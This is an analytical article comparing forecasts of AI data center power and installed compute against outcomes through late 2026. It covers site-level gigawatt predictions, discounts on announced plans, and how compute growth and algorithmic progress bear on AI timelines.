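Longer training runs need less power because they spread the same computation over more days. Leading runs had been getting about 50% longer each year, but many now last around 100 days, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and algorithms. When companies can no longer lengthen their runs, they could build bigger clusters, as the forecast assumes, or settle for less compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that they might settle for less, and it did not model in detail whether anyone can supply the power it forecasts.

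For AI as a whole, the same paper starts from 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and extrapolates to 2030 in four ways. Three are based on growth in the power of installed NVIDIA chips (64% a year), an aggressive expansion of chip production (70%) and the 2025 growth in capital spending (40%), and give 100 to 140 GW worldwide. The fourth is based on a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that spending would grow only 5% a year, and gives 60 GW. The headline figure of over 50 GW in the United States is half of the lowest of the first three estimates.

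Ostrovsky doubled that figure in July 2026, writing that US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The overview also says that data center power requirements double every year, which would take the US total well past 100 GW by then. The rough estimate from known sites puts the world's AI capacity at about 44 GW, and about 72% of AI compute is in the United States. That suggests US capacity is around 32 GW now and would reach 100 GW by the summer of 2028 if it doubled every year.

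The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts electricity use instead of capacity. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA expects data centers' electricity use to double from 2025 to 2030, and that of AI-focused data centers to triple. In this base case, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), total use rises from 485 to 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and the AI-focused part from 155 to 465 TWh. The IEA also has scenarios in which demand or efficiency grows much faster.

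Two other forecasts cover all US data centers, including those that don't run AI. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used projected shipments of chips and other equipment to forecast that data centers would use 6.7–12% of US electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) uses lists of data center projects to forecast 9–17% in 2030. The low end assumes that most projects under construction open by then, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high end assumes that all projects in both groups open, along with 30% of those in early planning.

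EPRI calls its range broadly consistent with Berkeley Lab's, and a quick calculation supports this. Berkeley Lab's range implies growth of 13–27% a year. If that growth continued for two more years and total US electricity use stayed flat, data centers' share would reach 9–19% in 2030.

The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, is given in chips rather than power. It projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from roughly 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

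The table shows the forecasts for total power and electricity as average draw. The conversions assume that sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, that Ostrovsky's 100 GW refers to capacity, and that the United States uses 4,000 TWh a year.

| Forecast | What it covers | Figure | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, August 2025 | AI, United States, 2030 | 50 GW of capacity | 30–40 GW |
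| EPRI, August 2025 | AI, world, 2030 | 100 GW of capacity | 60–80 GW |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | AI, United States, 2030 | 100 GW | 60–80 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused sites, world, 2030 | 465 TWh | 53 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centers, world, 2030 | 945 TWh | 108 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | All data centers, United States, 2028 | 6.7–12% of electricity | 31–55 GW |
| EPRI, February 2026 | All data centers, United States, 2030 | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 GW |

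### How much of the disagreement is real

Data centers don't run at full power all year, so 100 GW of them would use less than 876 TWh, which is almost twice the IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused sites. Comparing average draw removes much of this gap, since EPRI's world forecast is 60–80 GW and the IEA's is 53 GW.

*Scaling Intelligence* converts Berkeley Lab's forecast range into capacity in two different ways, giving 45–90 GW in one column of a table and 74–132 GW in the next. The first conversion implies that data centers use 60–70% of their capacity on average, and the second a little over 40%.

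The forecasts also disagree because some cover only AI and others cover all data centers. EPRI estimates that AI accounted for 15–25% of the electricity that US data centers used in 2024, which leaves an average draw of 15–19 GW for everything else. If this non-AI draw stays constant, Ostrovsky's 100 GW for AI corresponds to 75–99 GW for all US data centers, around the top of EPRI's 2026 range. The older forecast of 50 GW corresponds to 45–59 GW, near the bottom.

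Organizations disagree even about how much electricity data centers use now. S&P Global puts worldwide use in 2025 at about 788 TWh, 60% more than the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data attributes half to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA leaves out. S&P also works from installed capacity and assumes how much of it companies use, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly.

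One large disagreement remains after these corrections. If the United States keeps 72% of the world's AI capacity, Ostrovsky's figure implies an average worldwide draw of 83–111 GW, which is 1.6 to 2.1 times the IEA's 53 GW.

The disagreement is about growth, not the starting point. The IEA's 155 TWh for 2025 implies 22–30 GW of capacity, slightly more than the 18–27 GW estimated from chip sales to be running at the end of that year. The IEA expects electricity use to triple in five years, which is 25% a year, while AI's power capacity has recently been doubling every year. A single doubling would take the IEA's figure to 310 TWh, halfway between its 2025 and 2030 levels. The IEA expects shortages of turbines, transformers and chips to slow construction in the near term, but its base case requires a much sharper slowdown than the industry has shown so far.

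### Forecasts that proved too low

In early 2025, Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the power of the leading AI supercomputer from the 300 MW of xAI's Colossus, using the doubling time of about 13 months that they had found in six years of data. By November 2026, 20 months later, that trend gives:

**300 MW × 2^(20/13) ≈ 870 MW**

The forecast includes cooling, so it should be compared with facility power. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is about 1,740 MW of facility power, twice the forecast.

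Part of this difference may come from the starting point, because Epoch AI's estimate for the original Colossus is higher than that of Pilz and colleagues. Comparing IT power with IT power avoids this problem. Epoch AI lists Colossus at 278 MW in February 2025, and doubling every 13 months from there also gives about 870 MW by the end of November 2026. The actual record is about 40% higher. Pilz and colleagues expected the leading site to reach 1 GW in mid-2027, but New Carlisle passed that in March 2026.

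The forecast for total AI capacity in *Scaling Intelligence* also looks low. Even its fastest path, 70% growth a year from 10 GW, reaches only 29 GW at the end of 2026, while the estimate from known sites is 44 GW. That estimate could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The forecast's slowest path has proved too low. It assumed AI capital spending would rise from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. The big technology companies are on course to spend $777 billion in 2026, and if three-quarters of that is for AI, their AI spending will pass the 2032 figure six years early.

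EPRI has raised its forecast for how much electricity US data centers will use. In 2024, it expected them to use between 4.6% and 9.1% of the country's electricity in 2030, according to Energy Central's *AI, Data Centers And Load Growth*. The bottom of its 2026 range, 9%, is about the top of the old one. EPRI describes the new projections as about 60% higher, though both ends of the range have roughly doubled. It attributes the increase mainly to the surge in projects that developers announced or started building over the previous 18 months. Estimates of data centers' share in recent years, at 4–5%, are too coarse to show which forecast is on track.

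*AI 2027* has come closer. Its growth rate of 2.25 times a year gives 41 million H100e for December 2026, and the estimate from chip sales is 40–48 million. The two figures match partly because two errors offset each other. The forecast started from 10 million H100e in March 2025, which chip sales suggest was considerably too high, and compute has since grown faster than forecast. The world's compute would have to grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 in 2027 to reach 100 million H100e.

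### Five gigawatt sites, all late

Forecasts for individual sites have tended to err in the other direction. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five US sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The results below come from its later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for the other two.

| Site | Predicted for 2026 | Result by the end of November 2026 |
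|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | Late March (1.09 GW) |
| Colossus 2 | February | By mid-June (1.32 GW) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March | Not reached (0.76 GW) |
| Prometheus | May | Not reached (0.81 GW) |
| Stargate Abilene | July | November (1.15 GW) |

Three sites were two to four months late, and the other two are already six to eight months late. Epoch AI expects 80% of its operating dates to be within six months of the actual date, so each of the shorter delays is within its expected error. But random errors would have made some sites early, and none were. Forecasters should probably add several months to any date that assumes construction goes to plan.

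Some of the misses may be errors in size rather than timing. Epoch AI described Fairwater Atlanta as a borderline case from the start. The dates for sites that did reach 1 GW are also approximate, because Epoch AI may notice the change only when a new permit or image appears.

The forecast was more accurate for the five sites as a group. Epoch AI's forecast implied a total of at least 5 GW by the end of July 2026, and its later estimates put the total at about 4.4 GW. By the end of November, the total was about 5.7 GW because Colossus 2 had grown well beyond a gigawatt. Epoch AI also forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e of compute in 2026, which is close to the current estimate of 1.475 million.

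Forecasts made later in construction have been more accurate. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach its full 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter. That matches the current date of November, which is still unconfirmed.

### Discounting announced plans

Announced plans are the least reliable guide to future capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks 377 proposals since 2021 for data centers of more than 100 MW. Together they would need 306 GW, of which developers proposed 181 GW in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. By January 2026, 51% of the projects proposed in 2021–2024 were uncertain, delayed, stalled or canceled.

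Uptime Institute expects only a quarter of the planned power to come into use:

**50% of projects built × 50% of those reaching their planned capacity = 25%**

A quarter of 306 GW is about 77 GW worldwide, including data centers that aren't for AI. This total omits any power used by the half of completed projects assumed to fall short of their planned capacity. If those projects reach half their planned capacity on average, the total would be 37.5% of the planned power, or about 115 GW. The 25% figure is therefore better read as a cautious rule of thumb than as a measured completion rate.

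It is reasonable to expect much less than the listed capacity from some of the biggest projects. Uptime Institute lists Meta's Hyperion at 7 GW, while Epoch AI expects about 2.5 GW of facility power there by the end of 2029. The rest may be built later or not at all.

Such discounts apply to announcements, not to forecasts that already discount them. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects, totaling 16 GW, that developers planned to finish in 2026, and expected 30–50% of them to be delayed. SemiAnalysis disputes claims of this kind because its own forecast for the end of the year hardly changed in six months. Both could be right, since a forecast that didn't rely on developers' announced dates wouldn't have to change when developers missed them.

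### What the gap in 2028 means

The record for IT power at a single site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. If that continues, the largest site will have about 4,640 MW in May 2028. The largest project that Epoch AI lists for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, will have 2,263 MW, just under half as much.

Ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even the upper end of Epoch AI's usual error range, 1.4 times 2,263 MW, is only about 3,170 MW. The three record sites due in 2028 all fall below the range that should contain 90% of outcomes if the trend holds.

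The trend is much less certain. It is based on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by beating its own earlier record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates of those records, it got growth rates from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. At the slower rates, all the planned sites would fit the trend.

Epoch AI also fitted a line with a bend to the past and planned records together. The line grows 2.3 times a year before the bend and 1.5 times a year after it (a doubling about every 20 months). The bend falls exactly where measurements end and projections begin, so it could reflect a real slowdown or only an incomplete list of known projects.

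Missing projects are a less likely explanation for the gap in 2028 than in later years. May 2028 is 17 months away, and a typical US data center takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a site that hasn't broken ground would have to be built unusually fast to set the record by then. Expansions of known sites are more likely to narrow the gap. The estimate for Colossus 2, for example, rose by a third in one revision.

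The planned site would still exceed the older trend. If facility power doubled every 13 months from 300 MW in March 2025, it would reach about 2.3 GW in May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 2.7 GW. The list is therefore consistent with a return to the 2019–2025 growth rate after two unusually fast years.

The gap says little about the world's total compute, because companies can keep adding capacity at smaller sites while the record stands still.

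### Three paths for installed compute

A simple scenario shows how much growth would remain if construction stopped accelerating. Suppose installed compute has been growing steadily at 2.5 times a year and now stands at 100 units, so 60 of them are less than a year old. Companies then add the same number of gigawatts every year, but each year's chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per watt. The compute they add is 84 units in the first year, 118 in the second and 165 in the third:

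**100 + 84 = 184 (1.8 times)**

**184 + 118 = 302 (1.6 times)**

**302 + 165 = 466 (1.5 times)**

Growth slows sharply, but the total still more than quadruples in three years. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 instead, the total would reach 411.

The table compares this with uninterrupted growth and with no new power. The last column starts from the estimate of 44 GW of facility power worldwide in late 2026.

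| Path | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | World AI power after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 2.5 times a year | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 | 250 GW |
| Same gigawatts added each year | 100 | 184 | 302 | 466 | 100 GW |
| No new power, old chips replaced | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 44 GW |

The bottom row assumes that owners replace enough chips to raise the average efficiency of all installed chips by a factor of 1.4 each year. That would mean scrapping many chips that still work. If they replaced none, compute would stay at 100.

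Starting from the current estimate of 40–48 million H100e, the three paths reach roughly 690 million, 205 million and 120 million by the end of 2029. The highest is nearly six times the lowest, so a forecast of total compute depends heavily on how many gigawatts companies add.

On the middle path, EPRI's 2025 forecast requires construction only to continue at its present pace, whereas it once required rapid growth. Companies would add about 19 GW of capacity a year, roughly what the same assumptions imply for the past year, and end with about 100 GW worldwide. The IEA's base case implies 66–88 GW of AI capacity in 2030, so companies would have to add less each year than they do now.

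The top path requires about 250 GW by the end of 2029, far more than any of the forecasts above. Compute can keep growing 2.5 times a year for about another year, but physical and financial limits make three more years at that rate doubtful. The starting figure of 44 GW could be off by half in either direction, which would shift all the gigawatt figures by the same proportion.

### How compute feeds into AI timelines

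AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as matching human experts at nearly all work. These forecasts depend partly on compute. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, researchers need compute to test new ideas, and the compute available for inference limits how many copies of a model can run at once.

Many forecasters combine training compute with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. The product is called effective compute:

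**growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic gains can be large. EPRI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its models with around 10% of the compute used for similarly capable American models.

Suppose that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and that some milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

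| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times a year | 12.6 times a year | 2.7 years |
| 1.6 times a year | 4.8 times a year | 4.4 years |
| None | 3 times a year | 6.3 years |

If training compute stopped growing, the milestone in this example would still be reached, but more than three years later. Without algorithmic progress, reaching it would take 4.8 years even if training compute kept growing at its historical rate.

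The two factors are linked. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a shortage of compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. But AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies and could speed up the research. Wiblin cautions in the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding is only one part of AI research and that messier tasks could lag well behind.

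Training compute can also grow for a while without larger sites. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If training compute grows 4.2 times a year, it could use up that margin in about 1.6 years, though this would leave less compute for experiments and customers.

Recent progress shows that AI ability can be only loosely tied to total compute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human professional would need. Wiblin reports that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests, has also risen two to three times faster since the first reasoning models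 appeared in September 2024.

Growth in the world's AI compute did not speed up in the same way, and new compute has grown more slowly since 2024 than during the surge of 2023. Much of the improvement in AI agents came from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as programming. That training uses a lot of compute, but a forecast based only on the world's total would have missed the acceleration. METR's measure is also limited because it covers mostly well-specified software work, and its hardest tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models.

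Compute still matters a great deal to companies building AI models. The price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the supply of compute was roughly tripling every year. Wiblin thinks this is probably because AI's usefulness is growing even faster than the supply of chips. Forecasts of data center power can help estimate how many models companies can train and run, but predicting when human-level AI will arrive also requires assumptions about how quickly algorithms will improve and how much compute that level of ability requires.
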